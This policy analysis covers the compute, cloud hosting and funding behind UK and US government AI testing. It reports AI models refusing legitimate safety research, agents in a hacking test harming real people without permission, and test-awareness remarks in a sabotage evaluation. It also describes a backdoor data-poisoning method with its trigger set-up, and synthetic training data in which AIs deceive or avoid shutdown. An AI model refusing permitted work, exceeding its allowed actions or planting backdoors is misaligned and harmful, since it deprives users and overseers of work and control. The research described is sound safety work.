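| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
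| FrontierMath (expert mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| HealthBench Hard (medical advice) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains are uneven. Published software tests already use large token budgets, so extra tokens improved results little. *More compute, more capability*, AISI's July summary of this research, reports a gain of about 25% on software tasks, but that comparison starts from one million tokens. On medical advice, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. The FrontierMath gain of 11.7 points comes from only 12 problems, so it represents between one and two extra problems solved, and results varied widely between models.

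The team also counted an attempt as successful if any one of its submissions was right. This scoring is generous for medical advice, because a patient cannot pick the best of several answers, but more realistic for hacking, because an attacker usually finds out whether an attack has worked.

Hacking is also the area where the token budget matters most to a government evaluator. The team used results AISI had already collected from ten models on 71 capture-the-flag tasks, with up to 50 million tokens per attempt. All ten models were still improving at that limit. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only after using more than 10 million tokens. AISI also has a longer simulated attack called The Last Ones, whose 32 steps would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished it on a budget below 30 million tokens.

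AISI measures the overall effect with a time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon on hacking tasks from roughly 2 hours to 14. It also made the apparent pace of progress over the past year about 60% faster. AISI estimates these horizons by fitting a curve to success rates, so they are less certain than a count of solved tasks. But the error from a small budget is large, and it is dangerous because it makes models look safer than they are, especially new ones.

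### Deeper tests mean more work on the developer's machines

AISI used to estimate progress on its hacking tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. With five attempts at each of the 71 tasks, testing one model could use at most

71 × 5 × 2.5 million ≈ 0.9 billion tokens.

At 50 million tokens per attempt, the maximum becomes

71 × 5 × 50 million ≈ 17.8 billion tokens.

Actual use would be lower, because an attempt ends when the model succeeds. For a closed model, all these tokens pass through hardware that the developer controls, so a twentyfold increase in the budget gives the developer up to twenty times as much test traffic to read. It also makes the evaluator more dependent on the developer's usage limits, which could make a test shallow even if the developer doesn't refuse it. If a developer restricted AISI to a billion tokens a day, the smaller test could finish within a day,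 but the larger one could take more than two weeks, perhaps longer than AISI has before a model's release.

Evaluators will probably need more tokens over time. AISI found that the number of tokens a task requires scales with the time a human would take, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task twice as long requires 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens. AISI had earlier estimated, using the 2.5-million-token limit, that models' time horizons on its hacking tasks double every 4.7 months. If both patterns hold, an evaluator would have to multiply the tokens it allows per task by 3.5 to 6 each year to keep testing models at the limit of their ability. Newer models solve some tasks with fewer tokens, which would slow this growth.

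AISI does not say in its summary of the study who paid for the inference. The institute seems to pay for at least some of its use of closed models, since it lists cost control among the purposes of the Connect layer and tracks what its tokens cost. Developers may supply unreleased versions on different terms. Anthropic, for example, gave AISI a pre-release version of its Mythos Preview model for the hacking tests. If AISI pays, public money goes to the company under test, and a price rise reduces how much testing the institute can afford. The developer decides how large a test to fund if it pays instead.

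At an illustrative price of £1 per million tokens, the larger hacking test would cost no more than £17,800 per model, and the smaller one about £900. Real prices vary widely between models, and providers often charge less for text that a model has already processed. A national institute can afford these sums, so for now the developer's permission and capacity limit testing more than money does.

AISI is trying to get more information from each token it uses in testing. It has released a tool called optstop, which continues a test where the result is uncertain and stops it where the estimate is already precise. It is also working on ways to predict the results of expensive tests from cheaper runs. If these methods work, they would reduce the cost of testing and the amount of test traffic a developer sees, without new hardware.

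Testing open-weight models on a public supercomputer would avoid this traffic, but an evaluator that tested only those models would miss the latest advances in closed models. In mid-2026 AISI found that the leading open-weight models performed about as well at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier.

### Faults in AISI's own set-up

In July 2026 AISI described a two-week exercise in which its staff used several frontier models to search for security flaws in its platform. They tested a staging version, a separate copy for trying out changes, which held no real data. The simulated attacker started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach other people's data or steal their login credentials.

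The team compared three methods: a commercial coding agent reviewing the platform's source code, an AI agent working on its own, and a security researcher directing a model step by step. The code review produced the most warnings of serious faults, but many turned out to be harmless, and checking them took experienced engineers more time than either of the other methods required. The other two methods both found a serious fault in how the platform separated its users. By combining five steps, an ordinary user could reach colleagues' work and data without those colleagues doing anything. One model found the route for less than £150 in tokens, and the whole project used less than £1,000.

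The live platform had the same faults, which AISI has fixed. They came from how AISI had configured its environment, not from Amazon's ownership of the servers. A platform on Isambard-AI would also need rules about who can read which files and which programs can connect to each other, and engineers could make the same kinds of mistake there. The difference is that AISI or the university would be responsible for more of the system.

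This risk may be more pressing for an evaluator than the chance that Amazon reads its files, because Amazon has commercial reasons not to look, while a thief or hostile state would want to. A platform like AISI's can hold dangerous test questions and findings about unreleased models. Developers might also share less if they feared a leak. During the exercise, one basic commercial alarm system missed all of the agent's activity, although a more advanced one detected some of it.

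During the code review, an AI developer's machines may have processed the source code of the platform AISI uses to test that developer's products, because commercial coding agents usually rely on closed models. An open-weight model on public hardware could do the same review privately, though it might find fewer problems.

AISI had a more serious containment failure in 2026, when AI agents in a routine hacking test took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. In October AISI described security changes to its evaluations and the work still to do. A sandbox on a publicly owned machine would have needed the same restrictions, because the evaluator decides what its agents can reach.

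### Who gave to the Alignment Project

AISI also leads the Alignment Project, a research fund that takes money and computing time from companies whose models AISI tests. The fund started in July 2025 with over £15 million and pays outside researchers to study how to make AI systems behave as their designers intend. The UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists AWS and Anthropic among the backers, alongside public bodies and charities. AWS offered up to £5 million in cloud credits. Anthropic was also to provide computing resources, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, but the government gave no figure for its contribution.

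OpenAI and Microsoft began backing the fund in February 2026, when it grew to £27 million. OpenAI gave $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), almost half of the new money. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* gives no figure for Microsoft's support. If the £27 million includes the full value of Amazon's credits, OpenAI and Amazon together supplied up to 39% of it. Google is not listed as a backer. In May 2026 AISI also announced a partnership with Microsoft on testing dangerous capabilities and safeguards. Microsoft now supports AISI's grants, works with it on evaluation and builds models that governments test.

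AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications, of which 101 were shortlisted and 60 received grants. AISI assigned each shortlisted applicant a research sponsor, an expert who helped to improve the proposal. A panel that excluded these sponsors then assessed the final versions, and a selection board made the decisions. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) says that conflicts of interest were considered from the first review onwards.

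These rules separate the judges from the people who helped write the proposals, but not fully from the donors. Under AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, each funder could also review applications and score them by its own criteria, and those reviews could inform the final decision. AWS and Anthropic were funders from the start, so the rules gave them a possible say in who received grants. AISI has not reported in its account of the awards whether either company reviewed any applications.

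OpenAI probably had less opportunity to influence which projects were chosen. OpenAI said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its grant did not affect the selection and paid for more projects that had already passed review. The timetable supports this, since final applications were due in October 2025, four months before OpenAI's announcement. However, two of the fund's advisers have ties to developers. Zico Kolter sits on OpenAI's board, and AISI lists Sydney Levine as a visiting researcher at Google DeepMind. The advisers guide the fund's research focus, which gives them broader but less direct influence than choosing grantees would.

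The donated credits go to outside researchers, so Amazon could withdraw them without stopping an AISI test. A more plausible concern is that an institute hoping for another gift might soften its criticism of the donor. That incentive may have weakened during 2026. The government had promised a second round of grants for the summer, but AISI's *The Alignment Project* now tells applicants that a similar programme is unlikely this year.

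Britain could have replaced much of Amazon's gift with its own computing resources. At £2.50 per GPU-hour, £5 million buys 2 million GPU-hours, about 4% of what Isambard-AI can deliver in a year. But the 60 projects are spread across eight countries, and the national programme's general research route is for UK organisations. Giving foreign grantees access to part of Isambard-AI would have required a change of policy but no new hardware.

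### The case for renting

Renting cloud computing let the new AISI start work immediately. When the University of Bristol's team started work on the public supercomputer Isambard-AI in late 2023, it had no data centre and no staff to run one, according to the university. The full machine had not yet opened in late 2024, when AISI and its American counterpart tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. An evaluator that had waited for public hardware could not have run those pre-release tests.

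An evaluator's workload also rises and falls sharply. Running five attempts at each of 71 hacking tasks at once takes 355 sandboxes, and some tasks need several virtual computers. After the test, AISI may need hardly any until the next model arrives. On AWS it can start machines in minutes and stop paying when it switches them off. A share of a national supercomputer would also spare AISI the cost of idle servers, but a machine built for large scientific calculations is poorly suited to hosting hundreds of small networks under attack. Its operators might also reasonably object to running hostile software beside other people's research.

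The strongest security argument for AWS is that it made it easier to run the exercise that exposed AISI's mistakes. Because AISI describes its platform in code, it could keep a separate staging copy with the same defences and alarms as the live one, then let AI agents attack it without disrupting researchers. Few organisations that own their hardware would buy a second set for that purpose. AWS also supplies identity checks, encryption and activity logs that thousands of other customers use and test. AISI's own security engineering team can build on these tools and spend its time on the unusual risks of testing AI. On owned machines, the team would first have to provide the basics, and AISI would need staff to run the hardware, as Bristol does.

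Leaving AWS would protect the scoring rules, the unsolved answers and the comparisons between rival companies from Amazon, and would remove the risk that Amazon closes AISI's account. It would not change what developers see. AISI can get part of this protection more cheaply. It could encrypt its most sensitive files with keys that Amazon does not hold, at least while they are in storage. It could also keep copies of its logs and test code on a public machine and practise restarting a small version of the platform there.

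A rehearsal would show how long AISI would be unable to run tests if Amazon closed its account. Inspect and the sandbox tools already run elsewhere, so most of the delay would come from rebuilding the Run layer and getting security approval for it. AISI could shorten the delay by preparing a smaller platform and getting it approved in advance. That platform would need enough ordinary servers to test one important model, and AISI could use the rented cloud in its busiest weeks.

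## What the UK institute has used Isambard-AI for

When the UK government set up the institute in November 2023, it promised in a paper to Parliament that the institute would get "priority access" to AIRR's computing power, because evaluations and safety research would both depend on compute. Three years later, AISI does use Isambard-AI, but as far as published work shows, it does so mainly for experiments that involve training models, rather than to test the closed models that frontier developers sell.

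### From priority to dedicated access

The institute had priority access, but little computing power was available at first. In July 2024, Isambard-AI was still under construction, and Dawn, AIRR's other machine, offered only limited early access on about 400 Intel chips, according to a minister's answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

A year later, the government made a stronger promise in its *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), to "guarantee dedicated compute access" for AISI and for the Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies. A July 2025 statement to the UK Parliament repeated the commitment. The trade association techUK welcomed the roadmap but said "more detail is needed" on the new allocation plans.

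Users of Isambard-AI submit jobs to a scheduler, a program that starts each job when enough chips are free. Priority access usually moves a job to the front of the queue, but the job still has to wait for running jobs to finish. Dedicated access sets chips aside so that a job can start at once. An evaluator with two weeks to test a model would much prefer dedicated access.

The government does not appear to have published the size of AISI's share, the GPU-hours it has used or any rule for urgent jobs. The 2024 slides by Williams and Alam give no percentage for the institute's allocation, but they list reservations, which hold chips for a set time, among the options the machine should offer. It is unclear whether AISI can interrupt other people's work.

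University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer* (2026) gives GPU-hours for other projects, so the missing figures are not a matter of general policy. It lists 50,000 GPU-hours for a financial forecasting project, 180,000 for one on human movement, and more than half a million for one on British languages, but gives no figure for either of the two AI security projects. For scale, 1% of Isambard-AI would be about 54 chips, or 477,000 GPU-hours a year.

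AISI has used Isambard-AI since the machine's pilot phases, for work ranging from everyday coding to large-scale training, according to the University of Bristol's *AI Minister takes the stage with global tech giants* (2026). The government has therefore kept its promise at least in part, though only for work marked OFFICIAL. That is the only security level that applies to the Isambard machines, according to *Federated Single Sign-On and Zero Trust Co-design for AI and HPC* (2024).

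### How many documents it takes to poison a model

The better known of the two AI security projects is a joint study of data poisoning by AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. In data poisoning, an attacker plants harmful text where a developer will collect it for training. The text can create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger phrase.

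*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of documents is enough to poison a model, regardless of how much text it trains on. Earlier research assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text.

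The researchers trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per weight. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double that amount. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set and repeated every combination three times, for a total of 72 models. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. A model that learned the backdoor would write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

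The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model had seen more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the 13-billion-weight model's training data. AISI concluded that poisoning may be easier than people had believed.

The study gives good evidence about how models learn a backdoor, but much less about whether one would survive in a finished product. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and commercial developers train their models further before release. In a smaller experiment, the team poisoned GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, so that it switched from English to German. About 100 corrective examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30%.

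The study also does not make clear how much of its work ran on Isambard-AI. The team thanks the machine's operators but does not say which experiments used it. The team used Baskerville, a publicly funded supercomputer at the University of Birmingham, for one set of tests on an open-weight model called Pythia, and retrained GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's online service. The main remaining candidates for Isambard-AI are the work on the 72 models and some retraining of Meta's open-weight Llama.

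By a rough calculation, the full machine could have trained all 72 models in about 29 hours. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so the whole set needed about 2.5 × 10²³ operations. At 449 trillion operations a second per chip, the speed a different team reached on the same type of chip, that comes to about 156,000 GPU-hours.

But Javier Rando of Anthropic designed and ran these experiments, with advice from two Anthropic colleagues, and could have used Anthropic's own computers. The University of Bristol says the 250-document result came from a study that used Isambard-AI. According to the university's account of London Tech Week, a senior government official also cited the study as AISI work on the machine. Both statements support the view that Isambard-AI played some part, but they don't establish that the 250-document result was produced on it.

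### Training models on stories about AI

The evidence is clearer for the second project, which Geodesic Research, a research group in Cambridge, led with help from AISI. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) examines whether training a model on text about dangerous AI systems makes it more likely to act like one. One of the paper's six authors works at AISI.

The team compared four models, each with 6.9 billion weights and trained on about 550 billion tokens of text. It trained the first on ordinary web text and the second on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. It trained the third and fourth on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes choices. The systems chose badly in the third model's documents, for instance by deceiving people or avoiding shutdown, and chose well in the fourth's. The documents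 included imitation research papers, news articles and science fiction.

The team then told each model that it was an AI and gave it 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, meaning contrary to what its developers or users would want. The team drew 2,671 scenarios from articles and similar sources and wrote synthetic documents to match them. The other 1,503 came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so the team could use them to test whether the effect carried over to new situations. The last column below gives results after the models were also trained to act as assistants, with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

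| Training text | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios | Article scenarios after assistant training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% | 34% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% | 28% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% | 21% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% | 9% |

Good examples had a large effect that carried over to the textbook scenarios and persisted after assistant training. Bad examples had a weaker effect, raising misaligned choices by six percentage points on the article scenarios and not at all on the textbook ones. After assistant training, the model trained on bad examples did better than the one trained on ordinary text. However, when the team added the bad examples only in the last 1% of training, the rate of misaligned choices rose to 74%, and it was still 43% after assistant training.

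The models are small, and choosing between two answers is very different from acting in the world. The team could do only one training run for each condition, so it could not measure how much results vary by chance. The study also doesn't isolate the effect of fiction about dangerous AI. In a side experiment, stories with kind AI characters helped much less than documents about specific high-stakes choices.

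Most of the new training very probably took place on Isambard-AI. Tice and colleagues used 256 GH200 chips, the type in the Bristol machine, and thank the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing for access. A complete run took about 20,000 GPU-hours, or 4.7% of the machine for a little over three days. The team put the cost at about $35,000 per model. If AISI had a 1% share of Isambard-AI, it could do about 24 such runs a year.

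Even this project relied on closed models for part of the work. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the test scenarios, and small models from OpenAI and Google wrote some of the synthetic documents, alongside four open-weight models. The team could probably have used only open-weight models, with some loss of quality.

### A test that public hardware could not host

Some websites credit Isambard-AI with a much larger role. AI Tech Connect's *AISI on Isambard-AI* calls it the institute's "primary evaluation rig" and cites as proof a study of whether AI models would sabotage safety research. That study, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), does not support the claim, because it never mentions Isambard-AI or names any other machine. It tested four closed models: Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.

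The AISI team made each model a research assistant in a simulated AI company and gave it safety work that it could deliberately do badly without saying so. A second model played the users and made up the results of the assistant's commands. The team found no confirmed sabotage, but Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 often refused to help.

The test depended on access that only the developers could give, whatever computer AISI used. Anthropic let AISI read its models' full reasoning, but AISI did not have that access for GPT-5. When the models reasoned first, the early Opus 4.5 mentioned in 17% of cases that it might be in a test, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36%. The figure for GPT-5 was zero, which may only mean that AISI could not see where such a remark would appear. The early Opus 4.5 was also unavailable for one of the comparisons, so AISI used the released version instead.

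The table sets out where the main parts of the three studies ran.

| Work | Who held the weights | Where it ran | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training 72 models with poisoned data | The research team | Not stated; possibly Isambard-AI | Souly, Rando and colleagues |
| Poisoning Pythia | Anyone who downloaded them | Baskerville, Birmingham | Souly, Rando and colleagues |
| Poisoning Llama | Anyone who downloaded them | Not stated; possibly Isambard-AI | Souly, Rando and colleagues |
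| Poisoning GPT-3.5 Turbo | OpenAI | OpenAI's service | Souly, Rando and colleagues |
| Training models on text about AI | The research team | Very probably Isambard-AI | Tice and colleagues |
| Sabotage tests of Claude and GPT-5 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Not stated; the models on machines their developers chose | Souly, Kirk and colleagues |

Researchers can use public compute to train or test models whose weights they hold. Isambard-AI could not have hosted the GPT-3.5 training experiment because the researchers did not have that model's weights. GPT-3.5 needed more poisoned examples than Llama before it would comply with harmful requests, and the team could not determine why because OpenAI does not publish how its retraining service works.

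A public machine could still do some of the supporting work in a closed-model test. In the sabotage study, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulated the users, so an Anthropic model received AISI's detailed instructions for each scenario, including what kind of sabotage to look for. As with grading, an open-weight model on Isambard-AI could do this instead. However, AISI chose Sonnet 4.5 because it performed best in early trials, so replacing it might make the simulation less convincing.

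This division also affects how useful priority access is. AISI is under the most time pressure when a developer offers a closed model for testing shortly before release, but priority on Isambard-AI does little to speed up that test. Priority would help more when a powerful open-weight model appears. AISI may get no advance notice of the release, and nobody can reverse it, so quick results would matter to anyone deciding how to respond.

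### A developer as research partner

Anthropic, whose models AISI tests, was a partner in the poisoning study. Three of the 13 authors worked at Anthropic, four at AISI and six at the Alan Turing Institute. Owning the computer does not determine who chooses the question, designs the experiment or interprets the result.

According to the published list of contributions, Ed Chapman of the Turing Institute and Xander Davies of AISI ran the early experiments that led to the central hypothesis. Davies and Robert Kirk, also of AISI, led the project. The public side therefore seems to have had the main say over the research question, while Anthropic's researchers designed and ran the experiment that made the study well known.

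Anthropic had little obvious reason to distort this result, since it applies to any developer that trains on web text. The choice of research topic is a more realistic concern. Developers and governments both want to know how outsiders might attack a model, but a developer has less reason to help with research that could embarrass it, such as a study of whether its safety claims are accurate. If joint projects take up a growing share of an evaluator's staff time, its research could shift towards questions that suit its partners, even if nobody intends it.

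Some evidence counts against such a drift at AISI. Alexandra Souly, Kirk and Davies worked on both the poisoning study and the sabotage tests, and they reported in the sabotage tests that Anthropic's models refused to help with legitimate safety research. Working with Anthropic also gave the institute experienced colleagues whom it might have struggled to hire. But staff who judge a company's models may also depend on its goodwill for their next joint paper.

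Outsiders can check a joint result more easily if the materials are published. Tice and colleagues released their models, data and test questions. Souly and colleagues withheld their code and data because these might help attackers, so checking the poisoning result requires rebuilding the experiment. By the same rough calculation as before, training one of the smallest models would take about 30 GPU-hours, and one of the largest about 12,500. A British university could get enough time on Isambard-AI to repeat part of the study without Anthropic's involvement.

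## The US testing centre CAISI and its rented processors

Britain's institute can run open-weight models on a national supercomputer, while its American counterpart, CAISI, runs them on GPUs it rents from a cloud provider it has not named. In 2026 CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name used in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). It published the tests described below under its older name.

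### How CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Because anyone could download the weights, CAISI was able to run the model itself, and it reported on 1 May that it had done so on "cloud-based H200 and B200 GPUs", two recent types of Nvidia chip (CAISI, 2026). It could also have sent its questions to DeepSeek's online service or paid another company that already hosted the model.

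CAISI hosted the model itself, which kept its questions away from DeepSeek. This mattered most for PortBench, CAISI's unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in a different programming language. DeepSeek could not train on the questions or tell that the American government was asking them.

CAISI used nine benchmarks in five fields. The table gives seven of them, with two American models for comparison.

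| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% |
| PortBench (rewriting programs, unpublished) | 78% | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, unpublished set) | 79% | 63% | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 81% | 79% | 74% |
| FrontierScience (expert science) | 79% | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate science) | 96% | 91% | 90% |
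| OTIS-AIME-2025 (competition mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 97% |

To combine the results, CAISI borrowed a method from school testing. It treats each model as a student with an ability θ and each task as an exam question with a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

CAISI estimated the models' abilities and the tasks' difficulties by finding the values that best fitted the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks, giving each of the five fields equal weight. It then put the abilities on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. That 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve 93% of the tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving.

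DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months old, so CAISI put DeepSeek's model eight months behind the frontier. DeepSeek's own results suggested a gap of about two months. Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of tests. DeepSeek's model was close to the American ones on published science and mathematics questions and far behind on hacking and the two unpublished test sets. CAISI committed to its list of benchmarks in advance, so it did not pick them to produce a large gap, but a different list would give a different estimate.

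### What the reproduction check could catch

CAISI did not disclose which cloud it used, how many GPUs it rented, for how long or at what price. Many companies rent out H200 and B200 chips, so the supplier cannot be identified from the hardware. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive to run than OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, depending on the benchmark. It calculated this from the prices the two developers charge, so the comparison does not show what CAISI paid for cloud computing.

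If the host was Amazon, Google or Microsoft, it had a financial interest in at least one of the American companies whose models CAISI compared with DeepSeek's, and a low score for DeepSeek would make those models look better. It seems unlikely that the host supplied slow or faulty machines to make long tasks fail, because CAISI controlled the software on the GPUs and persistent faults would have given it a reason to complain or leave. Microsoft also offers DeepSeek models to its own customers, which gives it a reason to want DeepSeek to score well. A host would probably gain more from reading PortBench, which could help train a model that it owns or has invested in, than from lowering DeepSeek's score.

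CAISI checked its set-up by running GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and reproduced the score DeepSeek had reported. DeepSeek had a strong incentive to report the best score it could get, so the match makes it unlikely that a damaged copy of the weights, a wrong setting or a bad machine caused a serious fault.

The check is less likely to catch small or selective faults. CAISI later gave the standard error of DeepSeek's GPQA-Diamond score as 2.1 percentage points, so a loss of three points could easily be mistaken for chance. The GPQA questions are also short, so a fault that appeared only after hundreds of commands would not affect the GPQA score but would lower the scores for hacking and PortBench, where DeepSeek's model did badly. Even an accurate score can't show whether the host read the questions.

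The best way to address doubts about one host is to repeat the test on another. AISI has done something close to this for hacking. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that AISI's 70 tests of narrow hacking skills placed DeepSeek V4 Pro between GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.5, released that November, a lag of roughly five to eight months. AISI used different tests and probably different machines, so its result makes it unlikely that CAISI's host caused a large distortion, at least for hacking. CAISI could extend the check by running a sample of PortBench on a government laboratory's computer, without needing DeepSeek's permission.

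### What the later tests disclosed

CAISI disclosed more about its next evaluation of a Chinese model. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) explains that staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and installed them on "CAISI's own cloud-based servers", as they did with DeepSeek's models. They sent nothing to the Chinese developers' services or to other companies that host those models. For GLM-5.2 they used H200, B200 and newer B300 chips. CAISI again did not name the cloud provider.

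The staff ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 that halves the memory needed by storing each weight in one byte instead of two. They chose it because Z.ai, the developer, seems to serve that version to its users. This time they reproduced two of the developer's scores, partly to confirm that compression had not harmed the model. They also found that scores on the mathematics tests fell by 5–10% without a prompt that Z.ai recommends. An innocent choice of prompt can therefore shift a result by more than the GPQA check could reliably detect.

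CAISI reached the American models through online services, as it has to with closed models. The tests included PortBench, so CAISI sent questions it had kept from DeepSeek and Z.ai to machines chosen by OpenAI and Anthropic. Its agreements with those two companies may restrict what they do with the questions. CAISI also signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that works on ways to test models without exposing either side's secrets.

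GLM-5.2 performed about as well overall as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. In hacking it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which AISI also found closest to it. CAISI tested how readily GLM-5.2 would help with dangerous requests but did not test a version with its refusals removed, although the weights made this possible. It therefore treats its results on misuse as a lower bound.

A third test shows how hosting can limit an evaluator before a model's weights are public. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. On 23 July, AISI and CAISI jointly published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). They ran only a selection of their hacking tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup". They did not explain those specifics or say who hosted the model or on which chips.

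The two institutes used one benchmark of 41 tasks and The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step simulated attack. Kimi K3 finished the attack in one of ten attempts. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. The institutes' estimate of its overall hacking ability has a wider margin of error than their estimates for other models because it rests on one benchmark. If they had waited a few days for the weights to be released, they could have chosen their own host and run the full set of tests, but governments would have had less warning about a model that could not be recalled after release.

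### What CAISI's budget buys

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates CAISI's funding for 2026 at about $15 million. Up to $10 million is a direct grant from Congress, and the rest is one year's share of a loan from a federal technology fund. The Trump administration has asked Congress for $27 million for the 2027 financial year, including $16 million for faster testing of frontier models, assessments of Chinese models and similar work.

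IFP estimated the cost of two larger versions of the centre. A limited one, at $26 million a year, could run basic tests. A fully equipped one, at $84 million, could do everything that the administration's AI Action Plan asks of CAISI. IFP started from the cost of staff and added 10% for overheads. It then set outside contracts at 10% of that base and compute at 8%. If the $84 million consists of the base and those two additions, then

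base = $84 million ÷ 1.18 ≈ $71.2 million
compute = 8% × $71.2 million ≈ $5.7 million.

The table applies the same proportions to the other budgets. CAISI's real spending on compute may be quite different. The price of $4 per GPU-hour is illustrative, and halving it would double the GPU-hours each budget could buy.

| Annual budget | Total | Compute at IFP's proportions | GPU-hours at $4 | GPUs running all year |
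|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI in 2026 | $15 million | $1.0 million | 250,000 | 29 |
| IFP's limited centre | $26 million | $1.8 million | 440,000 | 50 |
| Request for 2027 | $27 million | $1.8 million | 460,000 | 52 |
| IFP's equipped centre | $84 million | $5.7 million | 1,420,000 | 163 |

Even when equipped, CAISI would have only about as many GPU-hours in a year as Britain offers a single project through the largest public access route to Isambard-AI, although its rented chips would probably be faster.

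On its 2026 budget, CAISI could still afford more than 20 tests a year like the one of DeepSeek V4 Pro, if each used 16 GPUs for four weeks. Sixteen GPUs can hold a model with a trillion weights, and four weeks on them is about 10,750 GPU-hours, which costs about $43,000 at $4 an hour. The money would run out much sooner if CAISI also trained models, since each of Geodesic Research's training runs on Isambard-AI took about 20,000 GPU-hours. CAISI may also have to pay for the tokens it uses on closed models.

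A tight budget could make the tests less thorough. CAISI limits a model to a million "weighted" tokens on each hacking task. Text that the model writes counts in full, new text that it reads counts about a quarter as much, and text that it rereads counts 2% as much. An agent that keeps rereading a long history could process tens of millions of ordinary tokens within the limit, so the figure is not directly comparable with AISI's 50 million. But AISI found that models were still improving at its limit, and CAISI would have to pay for more computing to find out whether the same is true at its own.

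For CAISI, then, staff are a bigger constraint than processors. IFP puts the full cost of a technical employee at about $350,000 a year, so its compute budget for the equipped centre would cover 16 of them. CAISI would need several such employees to run a small cluster of its own. The centre also has less reason than most cloud customers to fear being locked in to one provider. It runs its tests with Inspect, AISI's open-source software, and can load downloaded weights onto any provider's GPUs. If a provider raised its prices or closed the account, CAISI could probably move this part of its work fairly quickly.

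### The price of a secure machine

Owning its processors matters more if CAISI wants developers to hand over the weights of closed models. The Federation of American Scientists' memo *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged centre called CAISI+ with computers built for this purpose. CAISI+ would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run, compared with the $10 million a year CAISI received when the memo was written.

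The memo cites an estimate that a cluster for such tests needs only 128 to 512 GPUs. Renting them at $4 per GPU per hour would cost $4.5–18 million a year. Buying 512 chips at £25,000 each, the price that the director of Isambard-AI's centre gives for a GH200, would cost £12.8 million, about a tenth of the lower set-up estimate. Most of the rest would presumably go on security.

The federation wants the core of the facility to have no connection to outside networks and to meet Security Level 5, the highest in a scheme from the research organisation RAND. A machine at that level should withstand attacks by the most capable foreign governments. The memo cites the consulting firm Gladstone AI's view that no existing data centre or AI company is secure enough. Some tests would use secrets about nuclear weapons, which would give attackers another reason to target the machine. Without such a facility,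 the memo argues, the centre would run an unacceptable risk of theft if it held model weights.

Most of this protection would be wasted on models like DeepSeek V4 Pro, which anyone can already download. A secure machine would be worth its price only for closed models and secret questions. The developer of a closed model would still have to agree to install its weights, though it would find it harder to refuse on security grounds. The federation suggests that the government examine whether it needs new legal powers to obtain access.

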